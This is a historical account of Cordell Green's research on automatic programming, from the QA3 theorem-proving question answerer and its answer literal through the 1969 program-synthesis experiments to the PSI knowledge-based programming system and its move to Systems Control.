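# The founding of Kestrel Institute in 1981 and Cordell Green's work on automatic programming

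## How QA3 answered questions by proving theorems

Cordell Green (1941–2025) was an American computer scientist who in 1981 founded Kestrel Institute, a nonprofit research centre in Palo Alto, California, to work on automatic programming, which means having a machine produce a program from a description of what the program should do. By the 1960s compilers could translate a language such as Fortran into machine instructions, but a person still had to work out the steps of the computation and write them down. Some researchers in artificial intelligence hoped to have machines do this too. In his doctoral thesis, *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems*, Green (1969) used the term for writing, verifying and debugging simple programs. He came to the subject through his work on getting a computer to answer questions whose answers nobody had typed in.

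Green came to Stanford from Rice University and took his doctorate in electrical engineering. Reference works list John McCarthy, the inventor of the programming language Lisp, as his adviser, but Bertram Raphael supervised him day to day at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in nearby Menlo Park, where Green did the research as a member of the artificial intelligence group. Green took the idea of the "advice taker" from McCarthy, who had proposed the program in 1958. A user would give it facts and hints as statements in a formal language, and the program would deduce what followed from them. The user would improve its behaviour by adding statements rather than changing its code.

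In the thesis, Green described five levels of this ability. At the lowest, a new fact lets the program answer one new question, and at the highest, it changes the program's own strategies for finding answers. He placed his system, QA3, at the second-lowest level, where a new fact can let the program answer a whole class of questions.

### Clauses, refutation and resolution

QA3 was a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof of a claim from axioms, with a store of facts and a command language around it. It worked in first-order logic, a formal language of objects, properties and relations, with the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". The expression AT(George, home) states that George is at home. If a user told QA3 that this was true, it became an axiom. If a user asked "Is George at home?", QA3 treated the same expression as a theorem to prove. "Where is George?" became the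 claim that there exists some x for which AT(George, x) holds.

The prover first turned each statement into clauses. A clause is a set of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a simple statement such as MAN(Smith) or the negation of one. "Every man is an animal" becomes "x is not a man, or x is an animal", where x can be anything. To express that something exists without identifying it, the program introduces a function called a Skolem function. For "Every person at work has a desk", it introduces a function f and writes f(z) for the desk of person z.

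To prove a statement, the prover adds the statement's denial to the axioms and tries to derive a contradiction. If the denial cannot hold alongside the axioms, the statement follows from them. This is proof by refutation. The steps of the derivation use resolution, a rule of inference that J. A. Robinson published in 1965. It takes two clauses, one containing a literal and the other containing its negation, cancels that pair, and joins whatever is left:

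from p ∨ α and ¬p ∨ β, infer α ∨ β

(∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".) The rule is sound because α must hold if p is false, and β must hold if p is true. If the literals contain variables, the prover first looks for a substitution that makes them match. For example, replacing x with Smith lets MAN(x) cancel against ¬MAN(Smith). When two single-literal clauses cancel, the result is an empty clause, which is the contradiction.

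### From QA1 to QA3

Raphael had built a question answerer called SIR in 1964. It had a separate subroutine for each type of question, with the logic of set membership, or of parts and wholes, written into the code. In *The use of theorem-proving techniques in question-answering systems* (1968), Green and Raphael explained that this design could not scale because new types of question interacted with old ones in subtle ways, and the programmer had to rewrite large parts of the system each time.

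Their first attempt at a remedy, QA1, moved the general rules out of the code and into the data. A user could type in, for instance, that if v is a subset of w, then anything that belongs to v also belongs to w. Adding a new subject took minutes. But the two men called QA1's deduction "drastically" incomplete. It recognised only "and" and "implies", handled "there exists" only in some cases, and had no good way of avoiding loops. It could not answer "How many hands does John have?" or "Does there exist a person who is not a boy?"

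Green and Raphael dropped QA1 instead of repairing these faults one by one, and started again from automatic theorem proving, which until then had been used for mathematics. They expected this to work because everyday reasoning draws on a wide range of premises but seldom needs a long chain of steps. A prover too weak to be much use in group theory might therefore still be strong enough to answer ordinary questions.

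The result was QA2, which used resolution. When asked how many hands John has, it first returned NO PROOF FOUND. It had the facts that every human has two arms and every arm has one hand, but not the rule that numbers of parts multiply. Once that rule was added, it found an eight-step proof and printed the answer as TIMES(2,1). When asked for a person who is not a boy, it answered Judy after generating 92 clauses.

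Green wanted resolution above all for its completeness. A proof procedure is complete if, given enough time and space, it finds a proof of every statement that follows from the axioms. In *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems* (1969), Green treated incompleteness as a practical defect. SIR, James Slagle's DEDUCOM, a program called Simple Simon and Green's own QA1 all failed on some simple kinds of question whose answers could be deduced in a few steps from the stored facts.

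QA3 kept QA2's basic design but was faster and easier to control. Green and Robert Yates wrote it in Lisp for SRI's SDS 940, a time-shared computer, and users typed statements and questions at a teletype. QA3 used QA2's method of keeping irrelevant facts out of the search. One store, Memory, held all the axioms, and a much smaller one, Clauselist, held the clauses being used in the search. At the start, Clauselist contained only the denial of the question. The program brought in an axiom from Memory when it could resolve with a clause already in Clauselist, which was the only test for relevance. The program also favoured short clauses, since a contradiction needs two clauses of length one, and deleted any clause that a more general one made redundant.

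### The answer literal

A refutation of the kind described so far shows only that the answer is yes. If the denial of "something is an animal" leads to a contradiction, then something is an animal, but the empty clause at the end does not contain its name. The name was in the substitutions made during the proof. To keep it, Green added an extra literal, ANSWER, which the program attaches to the denial of the question and carries from clause to clause.

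His example has two axioms, that Smith is a man and that every man is an animal. The question is who is an animal, or in logical form, whether there exists a y such that ANIMAL(y). The proof takes five clauses:

1. ¬ANIMAL(y) ∨ ANSWER(y). This is the denial of the question with the answer literal attached. One can read it as "either y is not an animal, or y is an answer".
2. ¬MAN(x) ∨ ANIMAL(x). This is the axiom that every man is an animal.
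3. ¬MAN(x) ∨ ANSWER(x). The two ANIMAL literals have cancelled, with x in place of y. Any man is now an answer.
4. MAN(Smith). This is the other axiom.
5. ANSWER(Smith). The two MAN literals have cancelled, with Smith in place of x.

QA3 then printed YES, y = Smith. The prover never resolved anything against answer literals or counted them towards the length of a clause, so the search ran as it would have without them. The only difference was that QA3 stopped at a clause containing only answer literals, whereas an ordinary prover stops at the empty clause.

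An answer clause can contain more than one possible answer. Suppose the system has the axiom that either Smith or Jones is at work, and the question is whether anyone is. The denial, ¬AT(x, work) ∨ ANSWER(x), cancels against the Smith half of the axiom and leaves AT(Jones, work) ∨ ANSWER(Smith). The prover then uses the denial again, against Jones, and derives ANSWER(Smith) ∨ ANSWER(Jones). QA3 replied that x was Smith or x was Jones, because nothing in its memory settled who was at work.

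The same mechanism produced counterexamples. When QA3 could not prove a statement, it tried to prove the negation. In one dialogue, Green told it that Rob is a robot, that robots are machines and that no machine is an animal, then asked whether everything is an animal. The negation, "something is not an animal", is also a claim of existence, so its proof yielded an object, and QA3 printed NO, x = Rob.

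Green proved that answers obtained this way are always correct, meaning that they follow logically from the axioms, but they were not always informative. When asked whether each person at work has a desk, QA3 could reply only that the desk of y is f(y), where f is a function it had made up. The user then had to ask for the original statement about desks to find out what f meant. Because correctness was relative to the axioms, a prover can also derive false answers from contradictory ones. Green described a test that would have checked each new statement against the stored ones, but he had not yet built it in.

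### What completeness was worth

QA3 reported failure with one of two messages. NO PROOF FOUND meant that the program had proved neither the statement nor its opposite and had reached a limit of time or space on at least one of the attempts. A longer search might still find a proof, and the user could type CONTINUE to raise the limit. INSUFFICIENT INFORMATION meant that both searches had run out of steps to try. Because QA3's proof procedure was complete, it would eventually find any proof that existed, so this result showed that the axioms did not settle the question either way. Green's example was a question about a property R that occurs in no stored statement. The denial of the statement to be proved has nothing to resolve with, so the search ends at once. QA1 could not have justified such a message, because its failure to find an answer might have come from a gap in its logic.

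But searches do not always end. First-order logic has no decision procedure, that is, no method that always halts and reports whether a statement follows from given axioms. If it does not follow, resolution may go on producing new clauses for ever, and then the user sees NO PROOF FOUND however long the program runs. (Green and Raphael had muddled this in 1968 with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns systems rich enough to express arithmetic; Green's thesis has it right.)

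The limits of the machine mattered more. QA3 typically had room for a few hundred clauses per proof, and Green normally limited the search depth to 10, so the strategy was complete only within those bounds. Green wrote in his thesis that a procedure that needs an enormous amount of time is in practice indistinguishable from one that never stops, and that the ability to find useful proofs quickly matters more than any theoretical guarantee. Completeness ensured that a proof would not fail for lack of a rule of inference, but the search could still grow too large.

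### QA3 and its rivals

Green tested QA3 on questions that others had used to demonstrate their own systems. In two hours at the teletype, he entered all of SIR's facts as axioms. QA3 then answered essentially every question SIR had answered, except those that relied on a special heuristic of SIR's. It also answered all the questions printed in Slagle's paper on DEDUCOM. QA3 avoided two weaknesses of DEDUCOM, which sometimes needed redundant facts and could fail if it received facts in the wrong order.

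The clearest comparison used W. S. Cooper's 23 answerable questions on elementary chemistry.

| System | Questions answered, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| QA3 | 23 |
| Cooper's program | 19 |
| DEDUCOM | 7 |

These scores somewhat overstate QA3's performance. Cooper's program and SIR took their input in a restricted form of English, whereas Green translated everything into logic by hand for QA3. A program by his SRI colleague Stephen Coles later translated Cooper's questions, and QA3 answered them all again. QA3 also needed a few axioms that were not on Cooper's list, including that ferrous sulfide is a sulfide and that equality works in both directions. The proofs were also easy, as Green remarked, and he warned that success on borrowed test problems might not carry over to practical ones.

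The generality of QA3's method became a disadvantage on harder problems. The General Problem Solver of Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon did better on some of the most difficult puzzles because its users could supply information about which subproblem to attack next. QA3 had no such guidance built in. It also lacked automatic handling of equality, which made some problems very awkward to state. Answers took from a few seconds to a few minutes, and Green attributed most of the slowness to the SDS 940's version of Lisp, in which a single function call took about 1.5 milliseconds. A faster machine would fix that, but QA3 could still search in the wrong direction.

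### Logic as a programming language

Green noticed that writing axioms begins to resemble writing programs when the choice of axioms and search strategy decides whether an answer appears in reasonable time. He suggested in his thesis that the theorem prover could be considered an "interpreter" for logic, a high-level declarative language. He added that, as with other high-level languages, users would have little control over the efficiency of their "logic" programs unless they knew how the system searched. In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969), Green also wrote about techniques for "programming" in first-order logic, and he used the answer literal to build robot plans and small computer programs.

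This is the central idea of logic programming, in which a program is a set of logical statements and running it means searching for a proof. According to Kestrel Institute's *Dr. Cordell Green*, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave Green its Grace Murray Hopper Award in 1985 for establishing the theoretical basis of the field. The citation for his 1994 ACM fellowship, reproduced in the database entry *Cordell Green*, more accurately credited him with "several key aspects" of that basis.

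Green was careful to credit earlier work. Logicians had known since the 1930s that proofs of this type could in principle produce the objects whose existence they establish, and McCarthy had seen that resolution might be used to do this. Jared Darlington had already applied a related method to question answering, but it was incomplete and did not construct answers. Green claimed that his was probably the first working implementation of constructive proof by resolution.

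Green did not have a language in which a programmer could predict what the machine would do. Robert Kowalski in Edinburgh and Alain Colmerauer in Marseille provided one. Kowalski knew Green's work at first hand, having found errors in the mathematics of the answer construction before publication. In the summer of 1971 he visited Colmerauer's group, which was building a question-answering system for natural language, and they spent several days discussing how to express grammar in logic and parse sentences by resolution. Their collaboration led to Prolog, which Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel first implemented in 1972, and to Kowalski's procedural reading of logic. A clause of the form "A if B and C" is a fact about A and also a procedure for solving A by solving B and then C.

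The reading works because it is restricted to Horn clauses, the part of the logic in which each clause contains at most one literal without a negation. "Every man is an animal" is a Horn clause, but "Either Smith or Jones is at work" is not, so pure Prolog cannot state the axiom from which QA3 drew its "or" answer. The restriction let Prolog use a simple, fixed order of search that a programmer could follow and exploit, while a QA3 user who wanted to change the search strategy radically had to modify the Lisp code.

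## Writing programs from proofs: the 1969 experiments

In May 1969, at the first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Washington, Green showed how to use a proof's answer literal to build a plan or a program, as well as to find a name.

### Plans as answers

A fact such as "the object is at b" stops being true when a robot pushes the object somewhere else, so Green gave each such statement an extra argument, the state in which it holds. AT(object, b, s1) means that the object is at b in state s1. He represented an action as a function that takes one state and returns the next, so push(object, b, c, s) is the state that results from pushing the object from b to c in state s.

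His example has three axioms. The object is at b in state s1. If it is at b in any state, pushing it from b to c produces a state in which it is at c. If it is at c, pushing it from c to d produces a state in which it is at d. The question "Can the object reach d?" becomes the claim that there exists a state s for which AT(object, d, s) holds. Leaving out the axioms, the proof runs:

1. ¬AT(object, d, s) ∨ ANSWER(s). This is the denial of the claim.
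2. ¬AT(object, c, s) ∨ ANSWER(push(object, c, d, s)). If the object is at c, one push is enough.
3. ¬AT(object, b, s) ∨ ANSWER(push(object, c, d, push(object, b, c, s))). If it is at b, two pushes are enough.
4. ANSWER(push(object, c, d, push(object, b, c, s1))). The object is at b in s1, so this is the answer.

The name of the final state is also a plan for reaching it. The robot carries out the innermost function first, so it pushes the object from b to c and then from c to d. The prover found these steps in the opposite order because it worked backwards from the goal.

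Another of Green's examples involved an action with an uncertain result. A machine at a has to get to d. Action i takes it to either b or c, and nobody can tell in advance which. Action j leads from b to d, and action k leads from c to d. QA3 could prove that d was reachable, but its answer was "i then j, or i then k", which left open whether to do j or k after i. Green added axioms for a test that returns the machine's location and for a function that selects between two actions according to the result. The answer then became a single program: do i, and if the machine is at b do j, otherwise do k. Two alternative answers in one clause were a sign that the program needed a conditional, so Green had the prover call for the conditional axioms at that point.

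In the monkey and bananas puzzle, which Green took from McCarthy, a monkey has to push a box under some bananas, climb onto it and reach up. QA3 found this three-step plan from eight axioms after generating 28 clauses. The Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg without putting a larger disc on a smaller one, was harder. Several people wrote axioms for it, and many of their versions led to no solution. With a good set of 13 axioms, QA3 solved the three-disc puzzle, which takes seven moves, after generating 98 clauses. Green warned that four discs could be much more difficult.

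### The frame problem

One of the monkey axioms includes the fact that a box stays where it is when the monkey climbs onto it. Without it, QA3 could not have proved that the box was still under the bananas after the climb. Nothing that is true in one state carries over to the next unless an axiom provides for it, so whoever writes the axioms has to state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. McCarthy called this the frame problem. The prover also has to work through those statements again for every state in a possible plan. Green noted that the search takes a long time if a plan depends on many conditions.

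The problem was a practical one at SRI, where Green was testing these methods on a mobile robot. The robot was a cart with a camera and bumpers but no arm, so it could move things only by pushing them. Green wrote a single axiom stating that every object in the room except the pushed one stays where it was. To shorten the proofs, a separate routine checked whether two objects were the same. The axiom is false, however, if the pushed object knocks into another one. Green's remedy was to have the robot push, back away, look at the result and make a new plan if necessary. This feedback let him use simpler, less accurate axioms, which shortened the proofs.

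### Four programming tasks

For automatic programming, Green used "pure" Lisp, in which a program is a function that returns a value and has no other effect. QA3 needed axioms describing Lisp's functions and axioms defining a relation R between the input and the correct output. In his main example, R(x, y) means "y is x sorted". This relation is the specification, which states what the program must achieve but not how. Green observed that writing a test for a correct result is often much easier than writing a program that produces one.

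Given R, he could put four programming tasks to the prover as questions.

| Task | Form of the question | Result if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | R(a, b) | List b is list a sorted |
| Simulation | There exists an x such that R(a, x) | The sorted version of list a |
| Verifying | For all x, R(x, g(x)) | The user's program g sorts every list |
| Program writing | For all x there exists a y such that R(x, y) | A program f that sorts every list |

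In simulation, the theorem prover sorts one list itself, whereas in program writing it produces a program that can sort any list without the prover. The difference comes from the words "for all x" in the claim to be proved. To prove the claim by contradiction, the prover assumes that some input has no correct output and gives that input an invented name. The proof uses no other facts about this input, so an output constructed from the name will be correct for every input. Replacing the name with a variable turns that output into a program.

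Verifying or writing a program that calls itself also requires induction. An induction axiom for lists lets the prover conclude that a property holds for every list if it holds for the empty list and holds for any nonempty list whenever it holds for that list without its first item.

### The two sorting experiments

Green first tried a very small problem, putting a pair of different numbers in order. In Lisp, car(x) is the first member of the pair x, cdr(x) is the second, and cons builds a new pair. QA3 wrote this program, shown here in more readable notation:

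if car(x) < cdr(x) then x, else cons(cdr(x), car(x))

The program returns the pair unchanged if the smaller number comes first, and otherwise swaps the two. Green gave QA3 only the six axioms that the proof needed, so the search had no irrelevant facts to consider. The program does not call itself, so the proof did not require induction.

Green then asked QA3 for a program to sort a list of any length, and gave it much more help. He supplied a function called merge, which inserts a number into its proper place in a sorted list. The question specified that the program would be called sort and would take one argument. It also included the induction hypothesis that sort already works on cdr(x), the list x without its first item. QA3 still could not write the program in a reasonable time. Green found a correct proof by hand using the same rules, so the problem was the search rather than the axioms.

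A footnote to the paper reports that QA3 succeeded after he reformulated the problem with different axioms. The program was:

sort(x) = if x is empty then the empty list, else merge(car(x), sort(cdr(x)))

To sort (3 1 2), for example, it sorts (1 2) and then inserts the 3. Programmers call this method insertion sort.

In his thesis, Green printed the successful proof and credited Robert Yates with the suggestion behind the new axioms. The original axioms had defined "sorted" by comparing neighbouring numbers and "containing the same elements" item by item. The new ones left both terms undefined and gave only the facts that the proof would need, chiefly that merging a number into a sorted list produces a sorted list, and that the result contains the old elements and the new one. QA3 generated 286 clauses, about ten times as many as for the monkey problem. Green admitted that he had "somewhat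 'tuned'" the search strategy to the problem. The strategy gave low priority to clauses whose partly built program was just the empty list or contained many nested uses of one function.

The merge function and the induction hypothesis already contained most of the idea of insertion sort. QA3 derived a way to combine them and a separate case for the empty list. This was program synthesis, the construction of a program that meets a given specification, but a person had done most of the design.

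### What "no errors" meant

QA3 produced a proof of correctness with each program, and Green concluded that "any programs automatically written by this method have no errors". Like QA3's other answers, however, the programs were correct only relative to the axioms, which could be false. They also depended on the specification, R, which might not describe what the user wanted. If the axioms and the specification were both right, the program was correct for every possible input, which no amount of testing could establish.

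The sorting specification requires the input and output lists to contain the same numbers, but not the same number of copies of each. It would therefore accept (1 2) as the sorted version of (2 1 2), and a program that dropped repeated numbers would pass. Green avoided the problem by assuming that no number occurred twice in the input. If a user forgot that assumption, a program that had been proved correct could still lose data.

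The axioms about merge carry a similar risk. QA3 took them as given, so a fault in the actual merge function would also affect sort without showing up in the proof. The induction hypothesis also has to be right. If the user had let QA3 assume that sort already worked on x itself, instead of on the shorter list cdr(x), the prover could have returned sort(x) = sort(x), a program that never finishes. Green wrote that the user had to formulate the induction axiom carefully for each new recursive function, and he listed selecting or generating it automatically as a problem for further research.

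### PROW and the separation of proof from program

Equality was another difficulty, because the prover can substitute equal expressions for each other wherever they appear, which greatly increases the number of possible steps. For the pair program, QA3 used a rule of inference called paramodulation to make such substitutions. For the list program, Green allowed substitution in only one position of one relation.

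QA3 also stored all its knowledge as axioms, including facts about sorted lists, facts about Lisp and facts connecting the two. The prover could therefore try to use a fact about Lisp where it needed one about sorting. Green noted that such attempts did not advance the proof and filled the search with useless clauses.

Richard Waldinger and Richard Lee avoided this in PROW, a program-writing system presented at the same conference. PROW also used resolution, but its axioms described only the problem. A separate component, the post-processor, contained the information about the programming language and translated the finished proof into a program. It could turn recursion into loops and write in more than one language. Green called this separation "very promising", but he thought a system that wrote complex programs would probably need some axioms about the programming language so that it could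 reason about its code and make it more efficient.

### The objection from control

PROW reduced the number of irrelevant axioms, but its prover still had to search. Carl Hewitt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed a more radical change with PLANNER, a programming language he also introduced in 1969. Hewitt and PLANNER's defenders argued that a general theorem prover lacks control knowledge, meaning knowledge of when a fact is worth using. The statement "A implies B" does not specify when to use it. In PLANNER, a programmer could write it as an instruction to record B on learning A, or to try to establish A when B is wanted, and could recommend which instructions to try first. Terry Winograd used part of PLANNER in SHRDLU, a program that conversed about simulated blocks and moved them around. SHRDLU's success made the procedural approach popular in the early 1970s.

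Green's own group had already conceded much of this. In June 1969, the month of his thesis, Green, Yates and colleagues (1969) wrote a funding proposal, *Research in Advanced Formal Theorem-Proving Techniques*, that described the theorem-proving approach as "somewhat disappointing in performance". They blamed the inefficiency of existing provers and the difficulty of controlling their strategy. Even simple proofs involved a huge amount of irrelevant computation, and the search strategy was usually "frozen" into the prover's code. They asked for money to build a new prover with a language in which users could write and change strategies, within a more expressive logic that could also describe those strategies.

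PLANNER also had control problems. When one approach failed, it automatically went back and tried another, and in 1972 Gerald Sussman and Drew McDermott of MIT complained that this took too much control away from the programmer. Researchers therefore widely accepted the need for control knowledge but disagreed about where to put it. Green turned to writing down the rules that programmers use, while Waldinger continued to work with proofs.

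### Later work on deduction

In *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (1980), Zohar Manna of Stanford and Waldinger of SRI organised the proof as a table. Each row contains either an assertion or a goal, and may have a piece of program beside it. The pieces combine into a conditional when the proof splits into cases, and the program gains a recursive call when the proof uses an induction hypothesis.

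Their method also replaces Green's custom induction axioms with one general principle. The prover may assume that the program works on every input smaller than the current one, where "smaller" can mean any ordering in which no sequence decreases forever. No input is smaller than itself, so the prover cannot produce the useless program sort(x) = sort(x). The method still requires a suitable ordering, which can be hard to find.

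In 1981 Manna and Waldinger used the method to derive by hand an algorithm for unification, the matching step in resolution. Waldinger (2025), in *Automating the Derivation of Unification Algorithms*, used a theorem prover called Snark to find a proof for a generalised version of the problem. He dedicated the paper to the memory of Manna, Green and Mark Stickel, the main developer of Snark.

The new program takes two expressions and a record, θ, of the substitutions made so far. If both expressions have parts, it unifies the left parts first and uses the result as the record for the right parts:

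unify(unify(θ, left(e1), left(e2)), right(e1), right(e2))

The program thus nests one call to itself inside another, whereas QA3's sort calls itself only once. The program also checks whether one expression occurs inside the other. If so, no finite substitution can make them equal, and the program reports failure.

Snark found the proof automatically in about 10 seconds, and the program came directly out of the proof. It also found dozens of other unification algorithms from the same specification. But Waldinger had done a good deal of work beforehand. The proof needed a more general specification than the obvious one, and he did not know how to automate that step. He also supplied the ordering for the induction and a large collection of lemmas, which Snark or a person had proved separately. As in 1969, the specification gave the program's name and arguments.

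The guarantee of correctness had the same limits as Green's. Referees of an earlier version found that the proof depended on a false assertion, which cast doubt on the algorithm's correctness. The prover could not detect the mistake because it accepted the assertion as true.

The derivation is only a partly successful reply to PLANNER's defenders. It shows that a general prover can construct a program much more intricate than insertion sort. But Snark also needed control knowledge, in the form of numerical weights and an ordering on the symbols, which determined what it worked on next. Waldinger found good settings by experiment and called the process "something of a black art". Some orderings made the search longer, and some produced no proof. He suggested that large language models might be able to choose such settings and write some of the axioms.

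Waldinger acknowledged that deductive synthesis has had little effect on how people develop software. Exceptions include NASA's Amphion, which used a theorem prover to construct software for the Cassini mission to Saturn. Researchers are also extending Vampire, a faster and more modern prover than Snark, to write programs, which it tracks using Green's answer literal.

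## PSI and the move from Stanford to Systems Control

After finishing his thesis in 1969, Green worked at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972), the US Defense Department agency that funded much of the country's AI research. According to Kestrel Institute, he managed the agency's AI programme, helped plan its speech-understanding project, and assisted Larry Roberts, who was creating the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Green was probably there around 1970, since Roberts directed the agency's computing office from 1968 to 1973, according to the *Lawrence G. Roberts Interview* (1989), and the speech programme began in 1971, according to *A Culture of Innovation*, a history of the research contractor BBN.

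Green then taught at Stanford, where ARPA funded his research group in the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. *Progress Report on Program-Understanding Systems* (Green, Waldinger et al., 1974) is an early account of the group's work. Green's co-authors included Richard Waldinger, who had helped to write PROW, and David Barstow, Brian McCune and Louis Steinberg, who each later built part of PSI, the group's main system.

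### From axioms to programming rules

Green's group had complained in 1969 that general theorem provers spent most of their effort on irrelevant steps. For PSI, they wrote down rules about how programmers turn abstract descriptions into code, a method they called knowledge-based programming. Each rule covers one kind of program part, such as a set, and gives a more concrete part that could replace it, such as a list. The system does not have to prove from axioms that a list can represent a set.

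Green and McCune (1979), in *Technical Workshop on the Application of Artificial Intelligence and Spatial Processing*, argued that the method's promise lay in codifying the principles underlying programming and combining them with expertise in a particular application. As evidence, they cited their extension of PSI to apparently different kinds of programs with essentially the same knowledge base.

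PSI's designers also wanted to make programs easier to describe. A theorem prover needs a formal statement of the problem. *Building Program Models Incrementally from Informal Descriptions* (McCune, 1979) lists informal alternatives: conversation in English, pairs of inputs and outputs, and traces of a program's successive states. Green and McCune hoped that people who knew their own field could use PSI without being expert programmers.

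McCune's thesis was more cautious. He assumed users would be programmers and required their descriptions to be algorithmic, outlining the steps of the computation, whereas Green's formula for sorting had specified only the result. PSI therefore left more of the choice of method to the user than QA3 did. PSI's main tasks were to complete the description and find an efficient way to carry it out.

### Acquiring a description

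PSI built a complete description of the program in its acquisition phase, then turned that description into Lisp in its synthesis phase. Green's group divided the work into modules called experts and assigned each one to a single person. *Recent Research in Artificial Intelligence and Foundations of Programming* (McCarthy, Binford and colleagues, 1978) describes the main experts.

| Module | Main author | Job |
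|---|---|---|
| Parser and interpreter | Jerrold Ginsparg | Turn English sentences into pieces of a program description |
| Dialogue moderator | Louis Steinberg | Choose the next question and keep track of the topic |
| Explainer | Richard Gabriel | Phrase questions and describe the program in English |
| Trace and example expert | Jorge Phillips | Infer a program from examples of its behaviour |
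| Domain expert | Jorge Phillips | Supply knowledge about the application |
| Program model builder | Brian McCune | Assemble the pieces into a complete description |
| Coding expert, PECOS | David Barstow | Propose ways to turn the description into code |
| Efficiency expert, LIBRA | Elaine Kant | Choose between them |

The group's standard test was a small program called CLASS. It reads a list of requirements, such as the subjects needed for a job, and then reads each applicant's subjects in turn. It prints FIT if an applicant has every required subject and DIDN'T FIT otherwise. In the dialogue with PSI, the user called the requirements a "concept" and each applicant's list a "scene". The user typed a two-sentence outline of the program, and PSI asked about the missing details, including how the loop should end and what it means for a scene to fit a concept. The user answered that a scene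 fits if it contains all the relations in the concept.

Ginsparg's module stored the answers in a loose description called the program net, where "fit" became the logical formula "for every x, if x is in the concept, then x is in the scene." McCune's builder converted the net into a program model, a complete description that a computer could already run, though slowly. In the model, the formula became a single test of whether one set is a subset of another. The synthesis phase could then look for a good way to perform that test.

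The builder had to handle information that arrived in any order. McCune's example is the statement "A is a collection", which leaves open what A contains, whether it is a set or a list, how large it is and where the program uses it. Some of the builder's rules updated the model and created further subgoals for each new piece of information. Others, called demons, ran once the model contained the facts they needed, and checked, for example, whether two parts of the model were consistent. By 1978 the builder had 350 rules.

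Phillips's trace expert inferred programs from examples of their behavior. One such program was TF, which learns a concept by examining scenes. A user showed PSI the concept before and after each of three scenes, and said whether the scene fitted the concept. PSI inferred that when a scene fitted, TF should add any new relations in it to the concept and mark them "may". When a scene did not fit, TF should change "may" to "must" on every relation that the scene lacked. The module could not yet detect when a user had begun to give a trace instead of continuing the conversation.

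### From a set to a hash table

PECOS started from the program model and replaced its abstract parts step by step until only Lisp remained. By 1978 it had about 450 rules. Three of the steps it could take with the set of an applicant's subjects are, in simplified form:

1. A set can become a list of its members.
2. A set can become a mapping that assigns "true" to each of its members.
3. A mapping can become a hash table, a structure that calculates from each item where to look for it.

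If PECOS uses the first rule, it keeps the subjects in the list the user typed, and the program searches the list from the beginning for each required subject. If it uses the second and third, the program first enters the applicant's subjects in a hash table and then looks up each requirement directly. *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Using Efficiency Estimation in Program Synthesis* (Kant, 1979) reports that PECOS actually needed five or ten rules to get from a set to a hash table, followed by a few rules specific to Lisp. Using one bit for each possible subject would have been faster, but this requires a known range of subjects, and in CLASS a subject could be any string.

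LIBRA chose between these programs, first applying rules of thumb to discard unpromising options. One rule was to use a hash table for a large set if the program only added members, removed them and tested for membership. Another was to prefer a list to an array if the program often inserted and deleted items, because each change to an array may require shifting the items after it.

If several options still seemed plausible, LIBRA estimated the running time and storage each would need, then compared the products of the two. With m requirements and n subjects, the list version of CLASS may need m × n comparisons for each applicant. The hash-table version needs about n steps to build the table and m to look up the requirements, but each step takes longer than a simple comparison. The list is therefore a good choice when n is small, but the table may be better when n is large. PSI produced both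 versions from the same program model when given different estimates of size.

A larger program requires many such choices, and the combinations quickly become too numerous to examine. LIBRA therefore divided the program into fairly independent parts and concentrated on the decisions likely to affect the total cost most. It reconsidered a choice only if its estimate later proved very bad. This method did not guarantee the best program, and Kant described it as a middle course between constructing every possible program and always using a default.

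### What PSI produced

By September 1978, PSI had taken four variants of CLASS from an English dialogue to working Lisp. The parser had handled ten other dialogues, and the synthesis phase had coded about three versions each of five other programs, but McCarthy and colleagues noted that only some of these matched the dialogues. The programs included NEWS, which retrieved news stories by keyword, a similar program for recipes, and part of TF. Kant also used LIBRA for sorting programs and programs that generated prime numbers.

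Green and McCune made a broader claim in February 1979, when they listed CLASS, NEWS, TF and sorting programs among those that PSI had generated from English dialogues. The sorting example in the Stanford report had started from a handwritten program model. It was an insertion sort, the same method that QA3 had produced in 1969, but QA3's version sorted a list, while PECOS had to sort an array. A straightforward program would have needed a second array for the result. PECOS had rules for recognising that one part of the array shrinks as the other grows, so a single array was enough. The resulting program scanned the sorted part to find the right place for a number, then shifted the smaller numbers down in a second pass, which PECOS did not combine with the first.

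Barstow and Green also used the rules to explain how programs are related. *On Program Synthesis Knowledge* (Green and Barstow, 1977) derives bubble sort, sinking sort, quicksort and mergesort.

PSI was still a research prototype. Its parser had a vocabulary of just over 175 words and covered about seventy programming concepts, all for simple programs that manipulate symbols. The system also required a knowledgeable user. The Stanford group reported in 1978 that all of PSI could run without manual intervention. In June 1979, however, Green, Drazovich and colleagues were still integrating newer versions of its modules and did not yet have a complete running system (*Research on Knowledge Based Programming*, 1979).

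They also identified two general problems with program synthesis systems. A collection of programming rules becomes harder to maintain as it grows, and a system must limit its use of time and storage to write programs of practical size. Coded knowledge had reduced the search that made QA3 fail, but systems still had to control that search.

### Correctness without a proof

Unlike QA3, PSI did not produce a proof with each program. Green and McCune wrote that PECOS proposed "only legal, but possibly inefficient, programs". That is true only if every rule preserves the meaning of the program and PECOS applies it only where it is valid. People had written several hundred rules, and a mistake in one could cause an error in any program PECOS built with it.

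The Lisp code for CLASS, for example, does not do everything that its program model specifies. The model contains a message to print if the user types an illegal input, but neither of the two Lisp versions in the Stanford report includes the message. Both versions read whatever the user types. The omission did not affect the group's test run.

Barstow concluded in *The Roles of Knowledge and Deduction in Program Synthesis* (1979) that even a knowledge-based system needs some deduction to check whether the conditions for using a rule hold. His example was a hypothetical synthesis that PECOS had not carried out.

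QA3's proofs could not detect when a description did not match what the user wanted. PSI helped with this by letting users run the program model before it wrote the code, and Gabriel was writing the explainer, which would describe the program back to them in English.

### The move to Systems Control

Green left Stanford while PSI was still under development and took the project to Systems Control, Inc., a contract research firm in Palo Alto. At a meeting of early AI entrepreneurs, McCune said that DARPA had funded the work at Stanford from 1972 through 1979 and, after talking to Green, "agreed to just move the whole lab" (Computer History Museum, *AI*, transcript, 2018).

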